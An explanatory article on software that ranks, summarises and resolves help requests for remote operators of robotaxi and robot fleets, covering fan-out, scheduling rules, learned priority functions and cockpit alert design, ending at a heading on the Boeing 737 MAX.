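# Automated triage and decision aids for operators supervising many robots

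## What does triage software do between a robot in trouble and the person who helps it?

Robots that work on their own for most of the day, such as driverless taxis, still meet situations their software cannot handle, so the companies that run them keep *remote operators* on duty to help from a distance (robotaxi companies often write "remote assistance agent"). The operator's work starts with a *help request*, a message in which a robot, or software monitoring it, asks for a human decision, information or an action. Because one operator serves many robots, requests can pile up. A *triage aid* is software that takes over part of the work by ranking help requests, summarising them, proposing answers or resolving them itself. The word "triage" comes from emergency medicine, where staff sort patients by how much harm a delay would do to each.

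Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the American robotaxi company has about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per operator. Whether software can safely raise such a ratio depends on what it does to a request before it reaches the operator, and on what happens to the requests that wait.

### The path of one request

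In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies that develop driverless vehicles how their remote operators work. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and compared the operator's job to that of a dispatcher who advises a human truck driver, for instance about an unusual road closure.

A request starts with a trigger. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium that publishes best practice for automated vehicles, uses that word for circumstances that exceed what the driving system can handle. Waymo's threshold is lower. According to its letter to the senator, a car that is in no trouble and could confidently proceed may still contact an operator when extra context would help.

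In a simple example from Waymo's *Fleet response*, a car approaches a construction site where the cones stand in an odd pattern, and it sends a question about which lane they close. While it waits for an answer, the car keeps driving or stays still, based on the information it has. Software matches the question to a free operator trained for that type of question. The operator sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D drawing of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene came about. The operator may then simply mark a lane as closed, request that the car use a particular lane or, in the most complex scenes, suggest a path.

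The car's software checks the answer against what its sensors show and can accept, delay or reject it. In one case that Waymo described to the senator, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it. Once the car moves on, the operator returns to a pool and waits for the next request, probably from a different vehicle. The average exchange takes seconds, most of which the operator spends looking, understanding and deciding. The median one-way network delay is only about 150 milliseconds to Waymo's American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines.

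Other companies arrange the steps differently. A car from Motional, another robotaxi developer, comes to a safe stop, then sends the operator a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the operator can approve or replace. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests but cannot connect to a car at will, because internal software assigns the connections.

*Escalation* means passing a request from software to a person, or from one person to a more qualified one. Waymo escalates collisions to a senior team in the United States that also deals with police and towing. If nobody answers a request, the companies rely on a *minimal risk condition*, a safe state, such as being parked at the kerb, that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. An Aurora truck would pull off the freeway, and Interiano wrote that the missing reply should not affect the truck's safety.

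### Where software can step in

When several requests wait for the same operator, the software ranks them. It gives each an *urgency score*, a number or class that estimates how much harm delay would do, and puts the most urgent first. Ranking is separate from the matching that Waymo describes, which uses operators' training to determine who answers a request. The companies told the senator a fair amount about matching but very little about ranking.

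A summary saves the operator from piecing the scene together from raw feeds. Waymo's 3D drawing already does some of this work, and a sentence such as "stopped behind a delivery van, oncoming lane clear" would do more. Motional's system also proposes a solution, as does that of May Mobility, a shuttle company whose operators suggest driving choices or approve ones that the vehicle proposes. Checking a solution is quicker than finding one, but when checking, people often show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an aid's advice, or to overlook what it does not mention, without verifying it.

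Finally, software can settle a help request itself before any person acts on it, which is called *first-line resolution*. Waymo's cars already resolve the vast majority of their own requests before an operator replies, sometimes because the car gets enough driving data to answer the question and sometimes because the obstacle goes away.

These functions fit an older scheme from research on cockpits and control rooms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Summarising belongs mostly to the first two stages, proposing belongs to the third, and settling covers the third and fourth. Ranking is harder to place because a sorted list determines what the operator sees first, which is gathering, but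 its order depends on an inference about harm, which is analysis.

Designers can also set the amount of automation separately at each stage. A triage aid might analyse everything without proposing an answer. Or it might propose a single answer and send it unless the operator objects within ten seconds, which leaves most of the decision to the software even though it looks similar to asking for approval. A remotely assisted car always carries out the movement itself, so the acting stage only concerns who releases the answer to the car. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, the operator goes from solving problems to checking the software's answers.

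### Advice and remote driving

The help described so far is advice. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard for driving automation terms, distinguishes *remote assistance* from *remote driving*. In remote assistance, a remote person gives information or advice when an event calls for it, and the automated system continues to do all the driving. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane that looks too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. A remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates in real time and has the authority to overrule the automated system. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) records that the state aligned its legal definitions with these.

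The distinction between remote driving and remote advice matters for triage because a driver must attend to one vehicle continuously, while an adviser can leave a car alone between questions. Most of the companies that answered Senator Markey allow only advice. Tesla is the clearest exception, since its operators may, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained operator prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph to clear a lane on a fast road, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

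An operator's advice to a robot can cause harm. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, argues that what matters is whether the operator's decision can hurt someone, not whether the operator has a remote steering wheel. He gives the example of a Waymo car that ran a red light in January 2024 after a wrong command from an operator. A moped rider with a green light fell, though nobody reported an injury. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a finding by federal crash investigators that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an operator when it illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

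The companies reply that the car will refuse unsafe advice. That seems right for the cyclist, whom the sensors could see. The reply is much less convincing when the car requested help because it could not read the scene, since it then has little to check the answer against. Koopman's point therefore also applies to triage aids. Software that proposes or settles an answer about a traffic light is making a safety decision, however the standard classifies it.

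### How many robots can one person handle?

The usual measure is *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can keep working effectively at the same time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, build it from two durations. *Neglect time* is how long, on average, a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below some chosen threshold. *Interaction time* is how long, on average, a person must spend with the robot to bring it back to peak performance. Then

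fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The ratio is the number of other robots the operator can serve while the first one runs alone, and the "plus one" is that first robot. If each robot runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the operator can help nine others during those 9 minutes, so the fan-out is 10.

A triage aid can shorten the interaction time or lengthen the time a robot runs before it needs a person. If good summaries and proposals halve the interaction time to 30 seconds, the fan-out becomes 9 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 19. If the software instead settles half of the requests by itself, a robot needs a person only once every 18 minutes of running, and the fan-out is again 18 ÷ 1 + 1 = 19.

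The second calculation assumes that the requests left over take no longer than the average did before, and this is probably too kind. Software will tend to settle the easy ones. Suppose half of the requests took 30 seconds and half took 90, and the software removes the short ones. Neglect time still doubles to 18 minutes, but the average interaction rises to 1.5 minutes, and the fan-out comes to 13. Motional's figures hint at how the mix can change: unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and later about 6%, after the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. (Those are shares of the total, so they do not reveal how far the total fell.)

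*Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, splits interaction time into four parts, each of which triage software could shorten. The operator first monitors the robots and selects one, and ranking could speed up the selection. The operator then switches context, working out what the robot was doing and what went wrong, which a summary could make faster. A proposed answer could reduce the time spent solving the problem, and one-click approval could reduce the time spent entering the command. In Olsen and Wood's experience, entering the command was a minor part of the total when there were many robots, so improving the control panel alone would not save much time.

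They also use a slightly different formula, which divides the time a robot is active by the interaction time, without the "plus one". The two formulas agree if the robot keeps working while the operator helps it. If the robot stands still while being helped, as a Motional car typically does, their formula gives 9 in the example instead of 10, because only nine of the operator's ten robots are moving.

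### Why fan-out is an upper bound

The formula treats the robots as identical and independent and the interaction time as fixed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, point out that interaction effort rises as robots are added, because the operator has more to monitor and remember. The work can also run out, or the robots can get in each other's way. Crandall and colleagues add that after an operator switches to a robot, its performance may keep falling while the operator is still finding out what is wrong.

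Neglect time is also hard to measure. When Olsen and Wood measured it by letting robots run until they stopped making progress, they got figures well above those in actual use, where people stepped in early because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to get out of trouble. Neglect time also depends on the performance threshold, and accepting worse performance increases both neglect time and fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich note that simply slowing the robot down lengthens neglect time, which is not what a fleet owner wants. To measure these effects, experiments have to vary the size of the team, or give people more robots than they can use and count how many stay active.

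Even if both durations were exact, an operator at the full fan-out would still have no spare time. Ten robots that each need one minute in every ten fill every minute, and this works only if each request arrives just as the previous one ends. Suppose instead that requests arrive at random and vary in length, as in the simplest textbook model of a queue, and that the operator takes them in order of arrival. The operator is then busy about 83% of the time. A request waits two minutes on average before anyone opens it, and roughly one in ten waits more than five minutes.

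### Fan-out and the safe ratio

A five-minute delay may not matter when a parked car can't find a route around traffic cones, but it matters a great deal when a person is under the car. Fan-out measures average productivity, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases. The *safe ratio* is the largest number of robots per operator at which urgent requests are still handled correctly and in time, to a stated standard. The term means very little without a numerical standard, such as operators answering 99 of every 100 urgent requests correctly within 30 seconds.

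Ranking the queue barely changes fan-out, because it saves time in selecting requests but leaves the rest of the work the same. It does change the order in which robots get help. In the model above, a lone urgent request that goes straight to the front waits only for the operator to finish the current case, a little under a minute on average. That could raise the safe ratio, provided the software recognises the urgent request.

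Companies would answer that a car in a minimal risk condition can wait, in which case the safe ratio might be close to the fan-out. This is plausible for the cones. But the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that the argument assumes the car can reach such a condition without guidance, and that assumption is least likely to hold in the most urgent cases.

Waymo's figure of 43 vehicles per operator is the whole fleet, including any cars that are off the road, divided by the number of operators on duty. It is not a fan-out or a safe ratio. Calculating a fan-out from it would require knowing how often the cars send requests that people have to answer, and all seven companies declined to tell the senator how often their operators step in.

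### Misses, false alarms and the share of flags that are right

An aid that flags urgent requests can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is an urgent request that it doesn't flag, and a *false alarm* is a request it flags that is not urgent. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged requests that are urgent. It is often much lower than people expect from an aid that sounds accurate.

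In a hypothetical set of 1,000 help requests, 10 are urgent. The aid flags 9 of these and misses one. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, which is about 50 false alarms. The operator therefore sees about 59 flags, of which 9 are correct, a positive predictive value of about 15%.

The low figure comes mainly from the rarity of urgent cases. If 100 of 1,000 requests were urgent, the same aid would catch 90 and wrongly flag 45, for a positive predictive value of 67%. To reach even 50% in the original stream, it would have to cut its false flags from 5% of harmless requests to under 1%. How readily robots ask for help matters partly for this reason. Cars that request help when they could confidently proceed add harmless requests, each of which could trigger a false alarm.

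Whether 15% is too low depends on how the operator uses the flags. They are useful for sorting, because 9 of the 10 urgent requests are now among the first 59 instead of scattered through 1,000. But if each flag sets off an alarm, about 50 of the 59 alarms interrupt the operator needlessly, and operators may reasonably start to take them less seriously. The tenth urgent request is somewhere among the 941 that the software marked as able to wait.

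All these figures count only the requests that reached the queue. The thousand requests therefore exclude any *silent failure*, in which a robot is in trouble but no request or alarm is raised. An aid could score perfectly on every request it received while such a robot stood unattended.

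## How does software decide which robot gets attention first?

When more robots need help than there are free operators, the requests have to be put in order. Suppose one operator has three requests. The first came from a delivery robot stuck at a kerb. Each minute of delay causes 1 unit of harm, measured in money or on any other common scale, and helping the robot takes 1 minute. The second came from a jammed warehouse arm that is holding up a packing line. Its delay causes 4 units of harm a minute, and it needs 8 minutes of help. The third came from a taxi stopped on tram tracks. Its delay causes 20 units of harm a minute, and it needs 2 minutes of help.

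Each robot adds to the total delay cost at its own rate until the operator has finished with it, so the total is each robot's rate times the minute its help ends, summed over all three robots.

### Four rules for the same queue

| Rule | Order | Delay cost |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | robot, arm, taxi | (1 × 1) + (4 × 9) + (20 × 11) = 257 |
| Shortest job first | robot, taxi, arm | (1 × 1) + (20 × 3) + (4 × 11) = 105 |
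| Fixed severity classes | taxi, arm, robot | (20 × 2) + (4 × 10) + (1 × 11) = 91 |
| Cost of delay ÷ handling time | taxi, robot, arm | (20 × 2) + (1 × 3) + (4 × 11) = 87 |

First come, first served does badly here because the taxi arrived last, and its wait accounts for 220 of the 257 units. The rule needs no estimates, though, so estimation errors can't affect it.

Shortest job first needs only an estimate of handling time. It clears many requests quickly but doesn't account for harm, and it does fairly well in the example only because the taxi is a quick case. If the taxi needed 9 minutes instead of 2, the rule would put it last and the total would be 397, compared with 262 if the operator started with the taxi.

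With fixed severity classes, a designer decides in advance that a vehicle on tram tracks is "critical", a stopped packing line "high" and a stuck delivery robot "low". Operators can easily understand and check such a scheme, but it ignores handling time, which adds 4 units to the total penalty in the example. Handling the arm first makes the delivery robot wait 8 more minutes, for a penalty of 8 units. Handling the delivery robot first makes the arm wait 1 more minute, for a penalty of 4.

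The last rule makes that comparison for every pair. It divides each request's cost per minute by its handling time, which gives 10 for the taxi, 1 for the delivery robot and 0.5 for the arm, and serves the highest first. Schedulers call it Smith's rule, after a paper from 1956. Swapping any two neighbours in the queue that are out of order by this ratio lowers the total cost, so the sorted order has the lowest total. For these three robots that total is 87, the minimum across the six possible orders.

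The proof assumes that all requests are already waiting, that handling times are known and that losses from waiting grow steadily. In a live queue, the software can re-sort the requests each time the operator becomes free, but a request with a low ratio may wait for hours while more pressing ones keep arriving. The usual remedy is to raise a request's score the longer it waits.

### Time left before harm

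A steady cost per minute suits a stopped packing line better than the taxi, because a car on tram tracks does little harm until a tram comes. For such cases the software can estimate how long each robot has before it stops or causes harm, and rank the robots by that time. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) cite an early version by Zheng and colleagues (2013), who estimated the time until each mobile robot would stop and used it to prioritise them.

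Handling time still matters. If the tram is due in 9 minutes and helping the taxi takes 2, the operator has to start helping it within 7. That leaves time to help the delivery robot first, but not the arm, which would take 8.

Ranking purely by time left would put a delivery robot whose battery will die in 30 seconds ahead of a taxi that a tram will reach in four minutes, even though a dead battery is only a nuisance and the operator could not prevent it in time anyway. A sensible rule would also account for how bad the outcome is and whether help can still change it.

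### When one score per robot is not enough

All the rules so far score each request independently of the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, proved that no ranking of this kind is always optimal. They studied software agents that share one person's help. An agent that is missing a piece of information can look for it, work on other parts of its task, or ask the person.

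A small example that fits their model shows the difficulty. Every answer takes one minute. Robot A has nothing else to do, and it incurs a penalty of 3 for every minute it waits beyond the first. Robots B and C each have two minutes of other work, so neither incurs a penalty if answered by the end of the second minute, but each incurs 7 a minute after that. If only A and B are waiting, A should go first, because B can go second without a penalty. The same is true of A and C. But when all three are waiting, A should go last. Serving A first would push B or C into the third minute, for a penalty of 7, while serving A last incurs a penalty of only 6. Scoring each robot separately can't give the right order in every case, because A's score would have to be higher than B's and C's when A is paired with either one, but lower than both when all three are waiting.

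This matters for robots that keep working while they wait, as Waymo's cars often do. Wang and his co-authors address this by solving each task alone and each pair of tasks exactly, then attributing the extra cost of each pair to sharing the person's attention. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for deciding when to ask the person. Part of that reduction comes from better decisions about whether to ask at all, so better ranking alone would probably reduce the cost by less.

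Some agents can withdraw a question after finding the answer. Waymo's cars resolve most of their own requests before anyone replies, so a good ranking rule for such a fleet would factor in how likely each car is to resolve its request without help.

A single score can still come close to the best order. Dahiya (2023), in *Route Planning and Operator Allocation in Robot Fleets*, studied robots that cross a city and sometimes get stuck. An exact solution has to consider every combination of robot states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the fleet. Dahiya used a shortcut called the *Whittle index*, which is based on a hypothetical fee for each minute of an operator's attention. For each robot in its current state, the software calculates the fee at which helping it and leaving it alone would be equally good. Operators then go to the robots with the highest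 fees. The index accounts for how a robot's situation is likely to develop if nobody helps. In Dahiya's simulations, it was nearly optimal and beat the other methods that could handle large fleets.

### Learning from an operator's choices

These methods all need someone to supply the costs. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) tried to learn them from a person instead. An operator can compare four robots at a glance but not twelve, so the researchers trained a model on the operator's choices among a few robots and used it to choose among many.

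The procedure has four phases:

1. The operator drives one robot, and the software trains a simple control program to imitate those actions.
2. The operator supervises four robots running that program and takes over whichever one seems to need it most. The software records each choice along with the state of all four robots.
3. The operator moves to twelve robots. A neural network trained on the recorded choices scores each one, and the system automatically switches the operator to the robot with the highest score.
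4. The software adds the operator's new actions to the training data and retrains the control program.

The second phase uses a standard model of human choice, the *Luce choice model*:

chance of choosing robot i = e^(score of i) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all robots)

If the network gives four robots scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, it predicts that the operator will choose them about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% of the time. Training adjusts the network until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

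The formula treats each choice as a comparison. A simpler method would train a classifier to separate moments when the operator took over a robot from moments when they did not. But an operator who is busy with one robot can't take over another, so the classifier would learn that the second robot didn't need attention when it was only less urgent. Swamy and colleagues tested both methods in a video-game maze, using a trained program in place of the operator so that they knew the true scores. The comparison method picked the robot with the highest true score 79% of the time, and the classifier did so 32% of the time. Random guessing among the twelve robots would be right about 8% of the time. A study with twelve human participants also found that automatic switching improved the team's performance.

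In that simulation, a robot's true score was how much better it would do with the operator in control than alone. This is a better target than how much trouble the robot is in, because a robot that nobody can help gets a low score.

The method has clear limits as a way to rank emergencies. If the operator's own priorities are poor, the learned score can at best match them. The method also scores each robot independently, which fails when two robots are blocking the same corridor. In the simulation, each robot's state included only its position, angle and health, far less than a taxi's software would have to summarise. The network also learns only from situations the operator has met, so if the operator has never had to choose between a car on tram tracks and a stalled delivery robot, it has no examples of that choice to learn from.

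### Fleet-DAgger and its priority functions

Hoque and colleagues extended the problem to many robots and several people. The name comes from DAgger, a training method that keeps adding human corrections to a robot's training data. Their allocation algorithm repeats the same steps at every moment:

1. A *priority function* gives each robot a score, and the software sorts the robots by it.
2. A person who has only just started helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, so that people don't jump back and forth.
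3. When that time is up, the person stays if the robot still has high priority. Otherwise the person becomes free.
4. Each free person goes to the highest-ranked robot that nobody is helping. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

The priority function can be swapped out, and Hoque and colleagues compared several. The simplest gives priority only to robots that have already failed and need a person to reset them, such as a walking robot that has fallen over. Another puts uncertain robots first and failed ones after them. It measures uncertainty by training several neural networks on different parts of the data and checking how much they disagree about the next action. A third combines this uncertainty with the estimated chance that the robot will miss its goal. Hoque's team also proposed its own function, C.U.R., which puts failed robots first, then uncertain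 ones, then those at risk of failing soon.

They tested the functions in simulation with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, on two walking tasks and one in which a robotic hand turns a cube. In all three, the robots completed the most tasks with C.U.R. It also had the highest *return on human effort*, which is roughly the fleet's success divided by the human time it used, at up to 8.8 times that of the other functions. The supervisors were computer programs that switched between robots instantly and always understood the situation.

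With four real robot arms and two people, C.U.R. still performed best, but only by a small margin. One likely reason is that people often choose arbitrarily among several equally good ways to push a block. The networks then predict different next actions, and the software rates the robot as uncertain when it needs no help.

A more basic problem with C.U.R. as a model for urgent requests is that its purpose is to make the fleet learn and work efficiently. At the start of a run, it deliberately leaves fallen robots on the ground because people's time is better spent on demonstrations. Later, it puts a robot that has already failed ahead of one that is about to fail. This makes sense when the failed robot is lying harmlessly on a laboratory floor. It would often be the wrong order on a road, where the failed car may be safely parked while the other is drifting towards a junction. Hoque and colleagues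 mention that a fleet with safety at stake could be given a different goal, such as having as few failures as possible.

### Later systems

Later work replaced parts of this design. *IIFL* (2023) kept the Fleet-DAgger algorithm but replaced its uncertainty measure with one meant for supervisors who don't all do things the same way. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), trained predictors check whether each robot's current state may lead to a failure and, if so, alert a person, who watches and decides whether to take over. *FleetAgent* (2026) aims to use compact vehicle messages to identify cars likely to need an operator.

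In *HELP* (2026), two people typically supervise twelve robots. One, the remote operator, controls robots through a virtual-reality headset. The other walks the floor, resets robots that have stopped, and can flag a robot for takeover with a portable keyboard. A predictive model can also flag robots, and either flag sends the robot's camera feed to the remote operator. The paper calls the person on the floor the ideal judge of when a robot should be taken over, because they know when the model is likely to fail. So even a recent system built to save human time leaves much of the decision about which robots need help to the person on the floor.

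### Who answers: assignment at Tesla and Waymo

A working fleet also has to decide which operator gets the request. Rudin, Lettie and colleagues visited operations centres for automated vehicles, and their *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (2025) describes two models, one based on queues and one on assignment. Tesla seems to combine them, since its operators watch a queue but internal software assigns the connections. Assignment by software prevents operators from picking the easy cases, though Tesla's reply to Senator Markey did not explain how the software chooses.

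Waymo matches requests to operators by skill, and operators must pass a certification test for each type of request before they handle it live. Requests range from checking whether a car is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An operator who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must retrain. If one centre has an outage, the system reassigns that centre's work to another.

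A patent filing on uspto.report describes a system that gives each operator a score for each class of vehicle, uses these scores to choose who responds, and updates them from data recorded while the operator helps.

Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, tested a similar idea for nursing robots. Their software estimates each operator's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness, and scores the operator on how well these match what the failure requires. The score rises if the operator has worked fast in the past, especially when the failure is urgent, and falls with the share of the work the operator has already done. In a simulation with one on-site and one remote operator, the pair resolved 95% of failures within the time limit, compared with 78% under random assignment.

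The gain over random assignment is real but easy to overrate, partly because random assignment is a weak baseline. The on-site operator took 10 to 50 seconds per failure, and the time limit was never shorter than 50 seconds, so that operator succeeded every time under either method. Sending every failure to the on-site operator would have given a 100% success rate. The software shared the work among operators while losing few cases.

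Skill matching also affects how much the order of the queue matters. In the textbook queue used to show the limits of fan-out, a lone operator is busy 83% of the time, so 83% of requests have to wait. If operators are each just as busy but share one queue, about 49% of requests have to wait in a pool of ten, and only about 9% in a pool of seventy. Certification divides a large pool into smaller ones, so when only a few specialists can answer an urgent request, they are more likely to all be busy.

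Companies can also keep the queue short. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the senator that it tracks in real time how busy its operators are. When they are too busy, it says it will bring in more operators, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of taxis available. This should work well for a gradual rise in demand, but less well if a power cut, for example, stops many cars within the same minute.

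### Ranking rules in patents and commercial software

None of the seven companies that replied to Senator Markey disclosed a rule for ranking requests. Operators may do some of the ranking themselves, since Interiano listed the ability to prioritise among the skills Aurora looks for in them. Waymo designs its collision alerts to reach operators in about 100 milliseconds, but this is a transmission time and doesn't show where an alert enters the queue.

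Patents give a little more detail, although companies may never have used the designs they describe. A Zoox patent, *Remote operation queueing for autonomous vehicles* (Mertens, 2024), describes a fleet queue that prioritises requests and matches them to available operators. The robotics company Nuro applied for a patent on software that first decides whether a request needs a priority level. Requests that don't need one go straight to the monitoring team, and the rest join a queue according to their priority.

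Prosecution Insights' *Methods and Apparatus for Prioritizing Supervisory Requests for Autonomous Vehicles* reproduces the US patent examiner's initial rejection of Nuro's claims. The examiner rejected them partly because a person could carry out the steps with pencil and paper, and partly because an earlier application by Goldman and colleagues already covered most of them. That application lists the vehicle's speed, the number of people inside, if any, the length of the ride and the amount of traffic as possible grounds for priority, but does not specify how much weight each should get.

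Fleet software for warehouses and similar sites mostly relies on severity classes. The default dashboard in InOrbit's fleet software shows errors in red, warnings in yellow and normal readings in blue, and lists robots with errors and warnings first. Users can change the sorting and grouping. The standard readings describe the machine's health, including battery level, disk and memory use, and whether the robot has determined its location. A healthy robot blocking a fire exit would show only blue readings unless the customer had added one that detects the problem.

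Formant, another supplier, lets customers set their own thresholds. According to Formant's *Incident management*, a reading that crosses a threshold can raise an alert, message someone or send the robot a command. A robot can also stop and ask an operator to choose from a set list of answers, such as whether to continue or reroute when it sees a shape it does not recognise. The company's marketing page, *Stop Robot Downtime from Derailing Operations*, promises that critical problems with autonomous forklifts "get addressed first". In the documented system, the customer's thresholds determine how critical a problem is.

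### What a score needs

Much of the research assumes that the urgency of each request is already known, although determining it takes most of the effort in a real fleet. Genua and colleagues generated the urgency of each simulated failure at random. *FlyKites* (2025), a system for robots that explore unknown areas, defines each request for help by its robot, location, minimum duration and priority, and takes the priority as given.

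The number should be *calibrated*, meaning that it matches what actually happens. If the software gives each of many requests a 2% chance that someone is in danger, then someone should be in danger in about 2% of them. In the three-robot example, the taxi stays first as long as the software's estimate for it is above 2 units a minute, a tenth of the true value. But a tenfold error is easy to make with rare events. The taxi's 20 units might come from a 2% chance of a harm rated at 1,000 units a minute. If the software puts the chance at 0.2%, the taxi only ties with the delivery robot. A company would need several hundred similar cases to tell which estimate is right. In 500 cases, a 2% chance means someone is in danger in about ten, and a 0.2% chance means about one.

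Learned scores are not calibrated in this sense. In the Luce model, adding 5 to every robot's score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the scores show which robot the operator would prefer to help but not whether any robot needs help. Dividing such a score by handling time also makes no sense.

Mixed fleets also need a common scale. InOrbit lets customers apply one definition of an incident to robots from different developers, which helps with consistency, but "cannot find its position" means something different for a floor cleaner than for a forklift. Statistical rescaling does not fix this, because if the software measured each robot against the average for its own type, the floor cleaner's worst moment of the month would look as urgent as the forklift's. Someone has to decide how many minutes of a stalled packing line are as bad as one minute of a blocked tram, which is a value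 judgement that more data cannot settle.

The score also has to reflect who is nearby. A stopped delivery robot is a minor problem in an empty car park but a serious one if it blocks a wheelchair user's way off a busy road. Goldman and colleagues' list includes the people inside the vehicle but not those outside it. The patent examiner mentioned pedestrians near the car when describing how a person might rank requests by hand. Maps and timetables can supply some of this information, such as where tram lines run or when the school day ends. The rest has to come largely from the robot's own sensors, and a robot that asks for help because it can't make sense of a scene may also have miscounted the people in it. Tesla's passengers can request help, which gives operators a source that does not depend on the car's sensors, although a passenger may not see someone lying behind the car.

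## What can cockpit alert rules teach about ranking robot alarms?

Airline pilots face an older version of the same problem, because many systems on one aircraft may need attention at once. Cockpit designers sort the possible alerts into a few classes in advance, rather than calculating an urgency score for each fault. The classes depend on how soon the pilots have to notice an alert and how soon they have to act.

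In the United States, the classes come from *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule.

| Class | Crew must notice | Crew must act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | In due course | Possibly, afterwards | Any except red or green |

These classes measure time rather than damage, whereas the similar colours on InOrbit's dashboard mostly reflect the machine's health.

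Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for instance a light and a sound, or a light and a vibrating control column. An advisory usually needs only a message where the pilots regularly look. The rule also limits other uses of red and amber in the cockpit, so that pilots don't get used to ignoring those colors.

This version took effect in January 2011, replacing one from 1977 that, according to the FAA, prescribed only coloured lights. Most of the detail is in the FAA's accompanying circular, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), which the agency still lists as active. Manufacturers may comply with the rule in other ways. The FAA based the guidance on its own and the industry's experience of certifying aircraft, so it draws on a lot of practice, but readers can't tell from it how much each rule contributes to safety.

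### How alerts compete in a cockpit

The circular puts *time-critical warnings* above all others. An ordinary warning can start with a general alarm that makes the pilots look at a message. Pilots don't have time for that when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, so that warning has its own voice message or tone and a dedicated display directly in front of each pilot.

Several such warnings can occur together, as when an aircraft near the ground meets wind shear (a sudden change in the wind that can reduce its lift), rising terrain and another aircraft. Airliners typically rank these warnings in a fixed order: wind shear that the aircraft has already entered, then terrain, then traffic. One reason to put terrain before traffic is that avoiding traffic may mean descending, which would be the wrong move if the ground were the nearer danger. Only one alert should sound at a time, and a more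 urgent one interrupts a less urgent one if waiting would delay the crew's response.

Designers can also *inhibit* an alert, or stop it from appearing, during a phase of flight when it would be distracting or unnecessary. For example, an alert about a minor fault during take-off can wait until the aircraft has climbed. The manufacturer should show that the delay does no harm. If pilots inhibit an alert, the cockpit should display that they have done so.

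Grouping deals with faults caused by other faults. If a pump fails and three systems lose pressure, four messages would describe one problem, so the circular lets designers combine them into a single higher-level alert.

Each message should then lead the crew to the right checklist. A collection of cockpit guidance from the US Department of Transportation (DOT, 2013) divides messages into three parts: the system, the location and what is wrong. For example, "HYD", "L" and "LOW" together mean low pressure in the left hydraulics. Some cockpits open the checklist automatically. Time-critical warnings generally have no checklist, because pilots memorize the response.

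### Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in one engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 climbing out of Singapore with 469 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), reconstructs the alerts.

The A380's monitoring system has three alert levels and divides each flight into 12 phases, inhibiting certain alerts during some of them. When several things fail, it displays the most important procedure first, and the crew is supposed to finish that one before starting the next.

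The first message was for an overheated turbine, with instructions to idle the engine and watch it for 30 seconds. During that time a fire warning appeared for a second or two. Then the overheat message returned and the 30 seconds started again. Messages about hydraulics, electrics, flight controls, brakes and fuel followed. At one point nearly all the warnings reset together, then reappeared 27 seconds later.

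The pilots began to doubt the display because one message concerned a hydraulic system powered by the right-hand engines, although the damage was on the left. They opened the engine and hydraulic pages, talked it over and decided that the monitoring system was probably working. Airbus later told the investigators that every message had matched a real condition, so more accurate fault detection would not have reduced the number of messages.

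Some of the repetition was avoidable. One procedure reset the fuel computer, which brought back fuel procedures the crew had already completed. An advisory about low oil in the failed engine kept returning after they had shut that engine down.

The initial procedures took about 50 minutes. Meanwhile, cabin crew who could see fuel leaking from the left wing tried to call the cockpit, but the pilots did not respond. One pilot eventually went to look, and an off-duty Qantas pilot among the passengers showed him the leak on the in-flight entertainment system, which displayed the tail camera's view. The aircraft landed safely about an hour and three quarters after the engine failed and stopped 150 metres from the end of the runway.

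Putting the procedures in order clearly helped, but the crew also had unusual advantages. They had five pilots in a cockpit designed for two, an aircraft that remained controllable, and enough fuel to circle while they worked. Better grouping of alerts might have helped less than expected, because designers must work out beforehand which faults follow from which cause, and the investigators found that the damage exceeded what the official guidance on engine bursts had modelled.

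### The Boeing 737 MAX

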